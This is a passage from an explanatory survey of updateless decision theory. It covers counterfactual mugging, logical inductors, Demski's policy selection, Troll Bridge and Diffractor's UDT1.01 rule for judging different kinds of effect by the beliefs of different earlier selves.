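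Diffractor suggests excluding such environments by assuming *local affineness*. Roughly, this means that if the agent becomes slightly more likely to take some action at one decision point, the probability of a given observation changes by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the agent's policy. These effects add up, and they can't all be large because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. If the agent's choice at each of the 1,023 decision points could raise the probability of one observation by 1 percentage point, some policy would raise it by 1,023 points. So no observation can depend heavily on what the agent would do at every other decision point.

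Local affineness also makes environments much easier to describe. A general environment may require separate probabilities for each of the ten-step agent's 2¹⁰²³ policies, but about 4 million numbers are enough if the environment is locally affine.

But the agent still can't treat its decisions separately. In an example that *UDT1.01* calls the *Surprise Game*, it can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and it wins only if the monster is unprepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals *p*, the probability that the agent fights. The agent's expected payoff is then

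0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*².

This is highest, at 0.5625, when *p* is ¼. Every probability in the game changes in proportion to *p*, so the environment is locally affine, yet fighting is worthwhile only for an agent that rarely fights. In more complicated versions, the expected payoff is a polynomial like the absent-minded driver's, but with many more variables, and the agent has to search for its maximum. Diffractor settles for an algorithm that looks for improvements to the policy it expects to follow, which may find a good policy but not the best one.

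### Knowledge supplied in advance

In counterfactual mugging, the agent knows that the coin is fair, that Omega is honest and that Omega's predictions are reliable. The problem description includes these facts without explaining how the agent learned them. Diffractor points out that an "updateless" agent therefore depends on an enormous amount of information about its environment. This information is all in its prior, whereas a real agent would have to learn it.

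The answer can change if the agent lacks even one of these facts. Suppose it doesn't know how often Omega predicts correctly. Paying is the better policy only if Omega is right more than 55 per cent of the time, but an agent that starts out thinking every level of accuracy is equally likely expects Omega to be right half the time. By that estimate, paying is worth $20 and refusing is worth $25, so the agent refuses. If Omega is in fact right 99 per cent of the time, refusing is worth only 50 cents, while paying is worth $44.50.

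A better policy would be to pay only if Omega has a good record of predicting other people. An updateless agent can follow this policy because it can observe Omega's record. But its earlier self has to foresee that the agent might come across this evidence and know how much it would show.

We can use *learning theory*, the mathematical study of what an agent can find out from experience, to ask what a realistic agent could achieve. Given a set of environments, we look for a single method of acting that eventually does well in every one of them. For some sets, no such method exists.

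The *no free lunch theorem* in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows why an agent's earliest self plans badly. Suppose a learner has to work out which of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits have some property, and the property is chosen at random from all the possible ones, as in the theorem's proof. Even after seeing the right answer for 1,000 strings, the learner will be wrong about half the time on the other 24, because it can't infer anything about them from the answers it has seen.

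Learning is easy when there are few enough possibilities. If the learner knows that the property depends on a single digit, there are only 20 candidates (the digit in some position is 1, or it is 0). Ten random examples would identify the right one about 98 per cent of the time.

An environment that can respond to the agent's policy in any way is like the unrestricted property, except that it assigns results to 2¹⁰²³ policies instead of 1,024 strings. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor attributes about a decade of slow progress on UDT to people implicitly wanting an agent that does well in all such environments, which no agent can do.

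Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with predictors. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no deterministic program can get close to the best possible results, even on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This is because anyone can use the program itself to build such an environment where it does very badly.

Mistakes may also be permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a lifetime of rewards and the other to nothing, with no clue which is which and no way back. No agent can learn to choose well here, because it gets only one try. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) measures an agent's *regret*, the reward it has lost compared with the best policy for its environment. In general, an agent cannot make its average regret per step shrink to zero, but it can in *recoverable* environments,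 roughly those where it can always make up for its past mistakes.

An agent facing a predictor can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate experience. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how any random choice will turn out. Whatever the policy, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average than taking one. An agent that tracks what each action earns will come to take both boxes, and the predictor will then leave the closed box empty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a general result by Bell and colleagues. Agents that learn the values of actions cannot settle on a policy if some other action would look better to an agent following that policy, even if the policy is the best one.

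Diffractor thinks the objection that an agent is "just updating" if it learns what kind of environment it is in before making commitments seems forceful only while the contents of the prior remain vague. A method that eventually does well in every environment in a set will also do well under a prior spread over that set. Conversely, if an agent with a certain prior can expect to learn quickly, the prior must already favour environments in which learning is possible. A good prior of this kind contains the same assumptions that learning theorists state openly. The agent still has to discover who is predicting it, how well they predict it, and which commitments benefit it before it can be updateless in a useful way.

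### Observations that no plan covers

Anything that affects what an agent does, including the results of its own calculations, can count as an observation. *UDT1.01* calls an observation *plannable* if the agent could have written down in advance how to respond to it, and *unplanned* if the agent could not or did not do so.

For the woman with the umbrella, the look of the sky is plannable. Her policy is a *lookup table* with a row for a dark sky and a row for a clear one. To choose that table, she had to work out that it was worth 7.4 and the alternatives less. If the figures had come out differently, she would have chosen a different table and perhaps left the umbrella at home. So the figures affect what she does, but the table has no row for them. She could not have used the table to decide how to respond to the figures, because she chose it only after working them out.

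Real decisions depend on many such figures. Diffractor's examples include the value of making a sandwich when one is in the kitchen but not hungry, and the effect of one's wartime decisions on the chance of war breaking out in the first place. Agents rarely start with these estimates and have to think, sometimes for a long time, to get them.

The agent could also try to plan for the results of its thinking by adding rows such as "the sky is dark, and I have worked out that taking the umbrella is worth 6", but this makes the table vastly larger. If the ten-step agent also does a calculation with ten possible results at each step, it has to allow for 20 combinations per step instead of two. The formula above then gives about 539 billion decision points instead of 1,023, and each of them doubles the number of policies.

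The larger table wouldn't cover everything either. To fill it in, the agent has to calculate, for example, how good an action is when it has calculated one value for that action, given what it would do if it had calculated another. The results are new observations that the agent hasn't planned for. A still larger table could have rows for these, but choosing it would take even more calculation, so however far the agent extends its plan, the final version won't cover the results used to choose it.

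The earlier self could also adopt a policy that is a general instruction rather than a table, such as "when the time comes, work out which action is best and take it". *UDT1.01* distinguishes *narrow* policies, which depend only on plannable observations, from *broad* policies, which also specify how to use the unplanned ones. To an earlier self that has not done the calculation, a later self following a broad policy seems to act at random, even if the later self is sure to choose well, as with the prize behind one of two doors.

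The earlier self still has to choose the instruction, using estimates that are also unplanned, but it no longer has to anticipate every result. One proposal is for the agent to think for a while and then use what it has worked out to fix a narrow policy. But what it has learned by then is still an unplanned observation, and the policy doesn't specify how to respond to what it works out later.

### What an agent gains by waiting

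An agent that waits can choose its action based on what it learns. Suppose there are two equally likely states of the world and two actions, one matching each state. The agent wins $10 if its action matches the state and nothing if it doesn't. It averages $5 if it commits to an action now, but always wins $10 if it waits until it knows the state.

In general, let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the payoff when the state is *x* and the action is *y*. Then

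max over *y* of E[*f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ E[max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)].

The left side is the agent's average payoff when it chooses one action for all states. The right side is its average payoff when it chooses the best action in each state. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that waits could still take the same action in every state, and it switches only where another action is at least as good.

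A lookup table can sometimes recover the whole gain. If the agent will see the state before it acts, its earlier self can write "in state 1, take action 1; in state 2, take action 2" and be sure of the $10. In an ordinary problem like this one, the agent does as well by planning ahead as by deciding later if it can foresee the possible observations and knows which action suits each.

Now suppose the agent will see a red or a green light, each equally likely. One of the actions, A or B, is right for red and the other is right for green, but it takes a long calculation to find out which is which. Before doing the calculation, the agent gives the two possibilities equal probability. It has four tables to choose from:

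| Action on red | Action on green | Payoff if A suits red | Payoff if B suits red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| A | B | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| B | A | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| B | B | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Every table earns $5 on average, even though the agent will see the light before it acts. A later self that has done the calculation gets $10. The earlier self could also get $10 by using a table with rows for both the light and the result of the calculation, but only if it knew which calculation to do and what each result would mean.

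Waiting can also make the calculation easier. Once the ten-step agent has made five observations, it has only 31 decision points left and about 2 billion ways of dealing with them, few enough for an ordinary computer to check. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, recommends a procedure based on this. Like a chess player, the agent analyses a simplified tree and makes one decision. It then discards the branches it can no longer reach and uses the effort saved to study the rest in more detail before deciding again. Binmore likewise thinks an agent would be foolish not to recalculate after an event whose consequences it had not had time to explore.

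But the inequality assumes that neither the states nor their payoffs depend on the agent's plan. In counterfactual mugging the payoffs do depend on it, so an agent that waits to see the coin before choosing does worse than one with a suitable table. An agent following Hammond's procedure ignores its earlier intentions, so it would refuse to pay.

Diffractor also examines when an agent should expect to gain by leaving a decision to its later self. The later self will choose whichever action it then rates highest, so it will rate its choice at least as highly as any action the earlier self might have committed to. If the earlier self expects those later ratings to be accurate, it should prefer to wait. A logical inductor that runs for long enough will come to reason this way, provided it expects every action to be worth at least as much when its later self chooses it as when it commits to that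 action now.

This condition does not always hold. For example, two drivers may be heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one visibly locks the steering wheel, the other will swerve. But a driver who privately plans to decide at the last moment gets no such benefit if the other driver cannot predict decisions before they are made. The condition also fails if the earlier self has reason to think its later estimates will be wrong.

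Diffractor therefore proposes a minimum standard for an agent that is free to think. In any situation its plan could have covered, its way of responding should do at least as well as any action it could have precommitted to while ignoring its unplanned observations, including its own thinking. The agent need not find the best way to use those observations.

With the red and green lights, the agent must average at least $5 to meet the standard. Following its calculation earns $9 on average if the calculation is right nine times in ten, but only $4 if it is right four times in ten. In the second case, the agent fails the standard and would have done better to fix any of the four tables. An updateful agent also fails the standard in counterfactual mugging, where it would have done better to precommit to paying.

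## Choosing how long to think before fixing a plan

An agent that never fixes a plan refuses to pay Omega, but if it fixes one before thinking at all, it has almost nothing to base the plan on. It could compromise by thinking for a while, fixing a plan, and then keeping to that plan whatever it works out later, but it is difficult to decide how long to think first.

### Deals made in ignorance of mathematics

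Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes an agent that only wants to make paperclips. Omega tells the agent that it has been put in charge of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. This universe can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put an agent that only wants staples in charge of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The paperclip agent checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

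The staple-maker then asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, each would have agreed to hand control to the other, since an even chance of 10²⁰ is better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. If the staple-maker is right, agents should honour deals they would have made before they knew certain mathematical facts. Dai asked how far this goes, and what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

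Dai's practical example is two people building an AI together who have different goals for it. They could agree now on how much weight each person's goals will get, or let the AI settle the weights later, when it knows how much it can achieve for each of them.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats Dai's problem as a variant of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The agent must choose how it will respond before it has time to calculate the digit, although it will have time later. With the usual stakes, Omega asks for $10 if the digit is odd, and pays $100 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid the $10 had it been odd.

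A commenter on Dai's post argued that the agent should pay even after calculating the digit. Suppose the agent can't calculate the digit yet and has to write a program to take its place that will be able to. The agent must decide whether the program will pay when asked. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is even and loses $10 if it is odd. An agent that is willing to bet on digits will accept, and if it would write a program that pays, it should also pay when it is asked itself.

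Another commenter objected that the digit, unlike a coin toss, could not have come out differently, so there is no possible world in which it is even and the agent collects the $100. This commenter changed their mind more than once and ended up unsure how to think about such decisions.

### Logical inductors

These arguments depend on what an agent believes about a calculation it hasn't finished. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it using an imaginary stock market, where each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. If it gives 50 per cent to "the millionth digit of pi is even", anyone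 can buy or sell that share for 50 cents.

A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. *Traders* are programs that check the prices each day and try to profit from mistakes in them before the proofs appear. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $5, and from then on it makes 50 cents every day. A market is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

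The prices therefore can't contain a lasting mistake that a fast program could exploit. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

A market in statements about its own prices could have no stable price. For example, a share might pay $1 if its own price is below 50 cents, and traders might buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

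The definition barely constrains the early prices. The market can lose only a limited amount of money over a thousand days of bad prices, so someone could replace those prices with arbitrary numbers and the market would still be a logical inductor. An inductor that has run for only a short time may, for no good reason, assign a probability of 90 per cent to some digit being even. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can take a very long time to have any effect.

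### Planning early and acting late

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes using the same inductor at two different times. Suppose the agent can think for *n* steps before it must act, and let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number, such as the logarithm of *n*. If *n* is a million, *f*(*n*) could be as small as six. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
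2. It uses the probabilities it has reached to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for the remaining steps, up to *n*.
5. It takes the action that its policy assigns to the probabilities it has now reached.

A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input, just as the woman's umbrella policy took the look of the sky. One policy is to take whichever action looks best given those beliefs. This makes the agent updateful and earns it the full $10 with the red and green lights. Another is to pay Omega whatever the agent later believes about the digit.

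The number *n* may be too large for the early self to form beliefs about statements that mention it. Demski therefore has the early self evaluate each policy on an unspecified problem that would have given it the same number of early steps. In the example, that includes every problem with *n* from one million to just under ten million. The policy can still respond to the actual problem, because the later beliefs cover it.

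The list of policies has to grow with *n* so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will usually be one the agent has overrated. If it grows more slowly, a trader can detect the overrating and profit by betting against the highest-rated policies, which lowers their estimates.

### Paying on a mathematical fact

When Omega uses a digit of pi, the agent's decision depends on how hard the digit is to calculate. If the early self can't calculate it by time *f*(*n*), it treats odd and even as equally likely. Paying is then worth $45, as it was with the coin, so the early self adopts a policy of paying. By time *n* the agent knows that the digit is odd, but it still pays the $10. If the early self has already worked out that the digit is odd, however, it values paying at −$10 and plans to refuse.

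The early self may also have partial knowledge of the answer. If it gives probability *r* to the result that makes Omega ask for money, the expected value of paying is 100(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 100 − 110*r* dollars, which is positive when *r* is below about 91 per cent.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks what happens if Omega's question is whether a large number is prime, since the agent could use any number of rules of thumb to estimate the answer. Suppose someone picks a number near 10¹⁰⁰ at random. Omega asks for $10 if it is not prime, and rewards a paying policy with $100 if it is. The number is in fact not prime. The value of paying changes sign three times as the agent learns more:

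| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $45 |
| How rare primes of this size are | 0.4% | about −$9.50 |
| Also that no number from 2 to a million divides it | 11% | about $1.75 |
| That it is not prime | 0% | −$10 |

An agent could fix its policy at any stage of its knowledge, and no stage stands out as the right one. It therefore cannot simply stop thinking before it learns "the answer".

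Whether the agent should pay also depends on how Omega picks its questions. A commenter on the same post imagines Omega saying that it would have paid the agent if the second prime number were 4. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, the agent shouldn't pay even when it can't tell that they are false. But if Omega is as likely to choose true statements as false ones, a policy of paying could earn money on average.

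The agent also needs some idea of how hard the question is. Another comment describes an agent that relies on short proofs and faces a predictor that can use longer ones. That agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It is too weak to calculate the digit, so it also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate, and for all it knows the answer may be a few steps away. A logical inductor might do better, because it could learn from experience to expect digits of this kind to be hard to calculate.

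Stuart Armstrong suggested, in a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, that the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and commit to ignoring the relevant fact. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognize a mugging. Ignoring the fact is also sometimes wrong. If someone offers an ordinary bet on a digit of pi, the agent should calculate the digit and use the result.

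### A predictor weaker than the agent

*Agent simulates predictor* is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for *n* steps and the predictor for only *g*(*n*), a smaller number. By the time the agent acts, it can retrace everything the predictor did, so it knows whether the closed box contains $1 million. An updateful agent then takes both boxes, because this gets it an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor cannot follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

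An agent that uses policy selection can get the $1 million if *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), because the predictor then has time to repeat the short calculation by which the agent picks its policy. The early self doesn't yet know what is in the box, and it expects the predictor to fill the box if the agent's policy is to take only that one. It adopts this policy, the predictor sees this and fills the box, and the later self leaves the extra $1,000 behind. If the early self runs for longer than the predictor, it may already know what is in the box, in which case it will plan to take both boxes.

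The early self still has to find out what each policy earns. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, Demski notes that trying random actions isn't enough, because the predictor can't react to them and the agent learns from them only to take both boxes.

With policy selection, the agent occasionally tries a random policy instead. Its early self can't predict which policy it will pick, but others with more time can. When it picks "always take one box", the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent learns that this policy earns $1 million.

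The early self can also fit its policy to the predictor. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can take only that box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise, which adds almost $50 to its average. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent should always take only that box, because each percentage point of doubt costs it $10,000 and earns it $10.

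An agent that relies on proofs has more trouble choosing when to stop thinking, according to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. It has to stop early enough that the predictor can prove what it will do, but late enough to have proved that the predictor makes no mistakes. Because of Löb's theorem, there is probably no such moment. In contrast, a logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor whose methods are stronger than its own without proving that those methods are sound.

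*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes this problem from counterfactual mugging. Taking one box leaves the agent better off in its actual situation under any prior, while paying Omega leaves it worse off there and seems worthwhile only because of its prior. Demski suggests that the two kinds of problem may need separate mechanisms, with stronger guarantees for problems like the first.

A commenter replied, arguing from dynamic consistency, that an agent able to change its own code will soon drop any theory under which it refuses to pay. Demski answered that being fully updateless might be incompatible with logical uncertainty. If so, we might have to give up on designing an agent that never wants to change itself, or find another way to design one.

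### Too early or too late

The early self sometimes has to choose a policy while knowing very little. In one of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do so than never exist. If its early self already knows that it exists, it sees no reason to plant them, so the creator, foreseeing this, never runs it. To be sure of existing, the agent must choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

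With a smaller *f*(*n*), the agent gets more of these problems right, but its policy rests on worse beliefs. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it comes with no guidance on how to choose *f*. The theory describes what the agent will do once *n* is large enough, and with a slower-growing *f*, *n* has to be larger.

An early self that knew how little it knew could protect itself by waiting, but a logical inductor doesn't guarantee such knowledge either. In the example with the red and green lights, suppose the early self is 90 per cent sure, for no good reason, that A suits red, and gives its later calculation only a 50 per cent chance of being right. It values the table with A on red and B on green at $9 and waiting at $5, so it fixes the table and gets nothing if B in fact suits red.

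The same difficulty affects *UDT 2*, a looser proposal in which the agent decides as it goes along how long to think before fixing a policy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that the agent's early beliefs would have to be good enough to stop it from choosing too quickly.

Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which an even earlier self decides how the early self should choose the policy. Martín Soto, who had worked on such schemes, replied in the comments on Demski's proposal that more stages give more protection against unwanted knowledge but leave the first decision to a sillier self. Soto thinks the general problem cannot be solved, because an agent would have to know which information to use before learning it. To know that, it would need to have already thought for a long time or to have started with the right prior by luck. The remaining task is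 to find out which choices of *f* work well in practice.

An agent that lets an early self fix its plan can still learn. Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes updateless agents as scared of information. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent can learn anything it likes, because it reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information. Different priors lead to different answers, and no rule works for every prior.

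This causes particular trouble when two updateless agents meet. If both drivers heading for a collision are updateless, each has a reason to commit to not swerving before the other decides. But each must also work out how the other will respond to every policy it might choose, which takes longer than picking an action. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this situation "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both drivers commit early, assuming the other will swerve, they crash.

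### Troll Bridge

Policy selection fails on some problems whatever *f* is. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If the agent crosses while trying out a random policy, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should therefore cross whenever it is not trying out a random policy.

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when experimenting. The troll then blows up the bridge every time, which seems to confirm the agent's belief. But Demski argues that even an agent that starts with the right belief will eventually stop crossing. Let C be the statement "if I cross, I get 0". The argument, which Demski presents as a sketch, goes like this:

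1. Suppose the early self has a proof of C. It then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the policy it judges best is to stay.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be experimenting. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
3. So if the early self has a proof of C, C is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C. So the agent proves C.
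5. From then on, it crosses only when experimenting.

The agent reasons its way into not crossing a bridge that would have been safe. An early self that runs for only a short time won't have found the proof that leads to this decision. But a smaller *f* only postpones the failure, because if *f*(*n*) keeps growing, the early self will eventually run long enough to find the proof.

Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90 per cent of the market's wealth and strongly favours crossing. Demski replied that this trader would immediately lose all its wealth if the inductor assigns 100 per cent probability to a statement as soon as it has a proof. If the inductor only moves quickly towards certainty, the argument might fail, and Demski agreed that someone should check.

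In the separate post *Troll Bridge*, a troll punishes an agent if inconsistent logic leads it to cross a bridge. The post compares this problem to *Smoking Lesion*, a standard example in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that follows evidential decision theory refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Similarly, an agent at the bridge treats crossing as a sign that it is faulty.

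### Handing over to a stronger self

Policy selection also prevents the agent from using its extra thinking to reconsider the policy it has adopted, unless that policy allows it. The agent can still think further about which action to take. Demski suggests that a clever policy could have the agent work out what better policies would do and imitate them. But the adopted policy might not do this, and one that did would need a way to choose which policies to imitate.

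Scott Garrabrant describes the difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). If an agent starts out knowing all of mathematics and learns only from observations, its earliest self is as capable as it will ever be. That self can choose a policy it fully understands, and its later selves can follow the policy without thinking. But if the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the self that makes the plan. The early self cannot write down a response to everything its later selves might discover, so it has to put a complicated program in charge without fully understanding it.

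Garrabrant compares an early self directing a later one to a person directing a more powerful AI system. The weaker party designs the stronger one but may struggle to control it afterwards. The early self needs goals and instructions simple enough to use at the start, and it needs the later self to use all its extra ability to carry them out.

### Whether to ignore mathematics at all

To decide whether to pay the agent, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, argues that this question has no clear answer. A logical inductor's traders calculate pi in countless ways, including methods that nobody has discovered yet and methods that check their own results. To imagine a different digit consistently, Omega would have to change all of these calculations, then everything connected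 with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

Omega could instead change only the calculations it recognizes. But suppose two agents both know that the digit is the one on which Omega pays. Both are willing to plan to pay on the other digit, since they know it will never come up. Omega now imagines the other digit. If it doesn't recognize the first agent's calculations, that agent still gets the true digit in Omega's imagined world and still plans to pay, so Omega rewards it. If Omega does recognize and change the second agent's calculations, that agent expects to lose money, plans to refuse, and gets nothing. The agents behave identically in reality, and their rewards differ only because of the details of how they calculate. The post concludes that the problem is unfair in much the same way as one that penalizes an agent for its programming language.

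An agent can stay updateless about observations but use the results of all its calculations. A commenter on Soto's post defends this rule, arguing that it never discourages clear thinking and still lets agents cooperate in many common problems. An agent that follows it loses money when Omega bases its offer on a mathematical fact, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare.

Soto replied that there is no sharp line between what an agent observes and what it calculates. An agent following this rule might pay if it had read the digit in a book, but refuse if it had calculated the digit itself. Soto was more worried that other agents might not follow the rule, since they could gain by making commitments before finishing their calculations. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski also finds updatelessness sensible for observations and not for mathematics, but is uncomfortable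 treating the two so differently.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests that how long an agent should think before fixing its policy depends on what the predictor does. Suppose the predictor, Omega, uses a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On a 0 it asks the agent for $1, and on a 1 it pays the agent $2 if the agent would have paid on a 0. Before fixing its policy, the agent can look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75 per cent of the time.

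- If it always pays, it averages ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = 50 cents.
- If it pays only when the second bit is 1, it averages ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = 62.5 cents.

Looking is worth 12.5 cents if Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines a different hidden bit. If Omega instead always imagines the second bit as 0, the agent that pays only when that bit is 1 never gets the reward. It still pays one time in eight, so it loses 12.5 cents on average.

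Before fixing its policy, the agent should therefore learn as much as it can about whatever the predictor will leave unchanged. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it does not quite apply to logical inductors. To follow the rule, the agent also has to know what each predictor leaves unchanged. This may vary, so a fact that is safe to learn before dealing with one predictor could be harmful to learn before dealing with another.

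## Deferring to different earlier selves for different effects of an action

Under policy selection, one early self decides everything, and it is hard to choose one that suits every decision. Diffractor's sequence *UDT1.01* proposes that the agent instead divide the effects of an action into kinds and judge each kind by the beliefs of a different self.

### Three kinds of effect

An action's *causal effects* are its ordinary effects on the future, such as staying dry because one took an umbrella. They include anything that happens because someone later reacts to what the agent did.

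*UDT1.01* uses the term *retrocausal effects* for a decision's effects on the agent's own past. These effects occur because someone predicted the decision and acted on the prediction, not because anything travels backwards in time. When the hitchhiker pays at the cash machine, the retrocausal effect is the ride out of the desert.

A retrocausal effect can also be a reason not to pay. In *XOR Blackmail*, a house has a 1 per cent chance of having termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. Omega knows whether the house has termites and predicts whether the owner would send it $100 after receiving a certain letter. Omega sends the letter only if the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both.

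- An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. The average loss is $99 in payments and $100 in termite costs, or $199.
- An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and loses $100 on average.

The payment does nothing about termites, so the owner should refuse. The owner refuses in order to make receiving the letter less likely, unlike the hitchhiker, which pays to make its own situation more likely.

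*Acausal effects* are effects on branches that did not happen. In counterfactual mugging, deciding to pay after tails has the acausal effect that Omega would have handed over $100 after heads. Diffractor also gives an example from the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf, where some players are secretly on the werewolf team. Scott Garrabrant refuses to say which team he is on, even when he is a villager. If he answered as a villager, his silence as a werewolf would give him away, and if he lied as a werewolf, someone good at spotting lies would catch him. His silence as a villager therefore helps him in the games where he is a werewolf.

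### Which self to consult

Diffractor's rule assigns a self to each kind of effect.

| Kind of effect | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Causal | Its own present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Those of the past self that takes itself to be affected by the decision |
| Acausal | Those of the latest self that did not yet know which way things would go |

For the last two kinds of effect, the agent looks for an earlier self that could still have committed it to an action, had beliefs about what the commitment would achieve, and had not yet seen the effects. If several selves qualify, the agent uses the most recent, which knows the most. The hitchhiker, for example, defers to its self in the desert just before Omega decides.

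To see how this differs from fixing a plan at the start, suppose an agent hears of Omega's coin game on Monday. It knows nothing about how well Omega predicts, so it treats every level of accuracy as equally likely. On Tuesday it learns from Omega's record that 99 per cent of Omega's predictions are right. On Wednesday Omega makes its prediction and tosses the coin, which lands on tails.

| Self | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Prefers to |
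|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's | $20 | $25 | Refuse |
| Tuesday's | $44.50 | $0.50 | Pay |
| Wednesday's, after the toss | −$10 | $0 | Refuse |

An agent bound by the plan that looked best on Monday refuses to pay, and so does an updateful agent on Wednesday. Under Diffractor's rule, the agent follows Tuesday's self and pays, using everything it learned about Omega but not the result of the toss.

Diffractor considers four other selves the agent might consult and rejects them all:

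- A self in another branch, such as one that saw heads, has no power to bind the agent, because it is not in the agent's past. Its beliefs may also be impossible to work out. If Omega used a digit of pi, there would be no fact about what the agent would believe if the digit were different.
- A future self will know more, but the agent doesn't have its beliefs yet.
- A more recent past self, such as Wednesday's just after the toss, regards the matter as settled and sees no reason to pay. Tuesday's self had more power to commit the agent and would not have wanted it to reason that way.
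- A more distant self, such as Monday's, would rather put the decision off until it knew more.

Monday's self can expect at most $25 if it commits at once, but about $35 if it waits to learn Omega's accuracy and then picks the better policy.

### When to leave the choice to a later self

Monday's self was right to wait, but waiting is not always better. Diffractor's case for it rests on an assumption that Diffractor calls the most critical and dubious one in the argument: committing to an action *a* now is worth no more than the rating the earlier self expects *a* to get later, if it leaves the choice open. In symbols, where V is the earlier self's valuation and V′ the later self's:

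V(commit to *a* now) ≤ E[V′(*a*) | leave the choice open].

The assumption fails when an opponent can see the agent's present commitments but cannot predict its later decisions, as with the two drivers heading for a collision. Suppose a thief is considering threatening to break a shopkeeper's $50 window unless the shopkeeper hands over $20. The thief can see whether the shopkeeper has already made it impossible to pay, for example by using a safe that nobody on the premises can open. If not, the thief assumes that shopkeepers give in, and makes the threat.

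If the shopkeeper commits in the morning to refusing, the thief stays away and the shopkeeper loses nothing. If the shopkeeper leaves the choice open, the thief arrives in the afternoon, when refusing is worth −$50 and paying is worth −$20, so the shopkeeper pays. The assumption fails here because it would require $0 to be no more than −$50.

A thief who could foresee a refusal would do less damage, because the shopkeeper could leave the choice open, be ready to refuse, and never receive a threat. That would be an ordinary retrocausal effect. The problem arises when the thief responds to a locked safe but not to the shopkeeper's readiness to refuse.

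### The fourth term

Diffractor first expected the rule to have three terms, one for each kind of effect. The derivation produced a fourth, which corrects the later self's estimates where the earlier self expected them to be wrong. It covers cases where making a commitment early gives it some special force that the later self doesn't account for.

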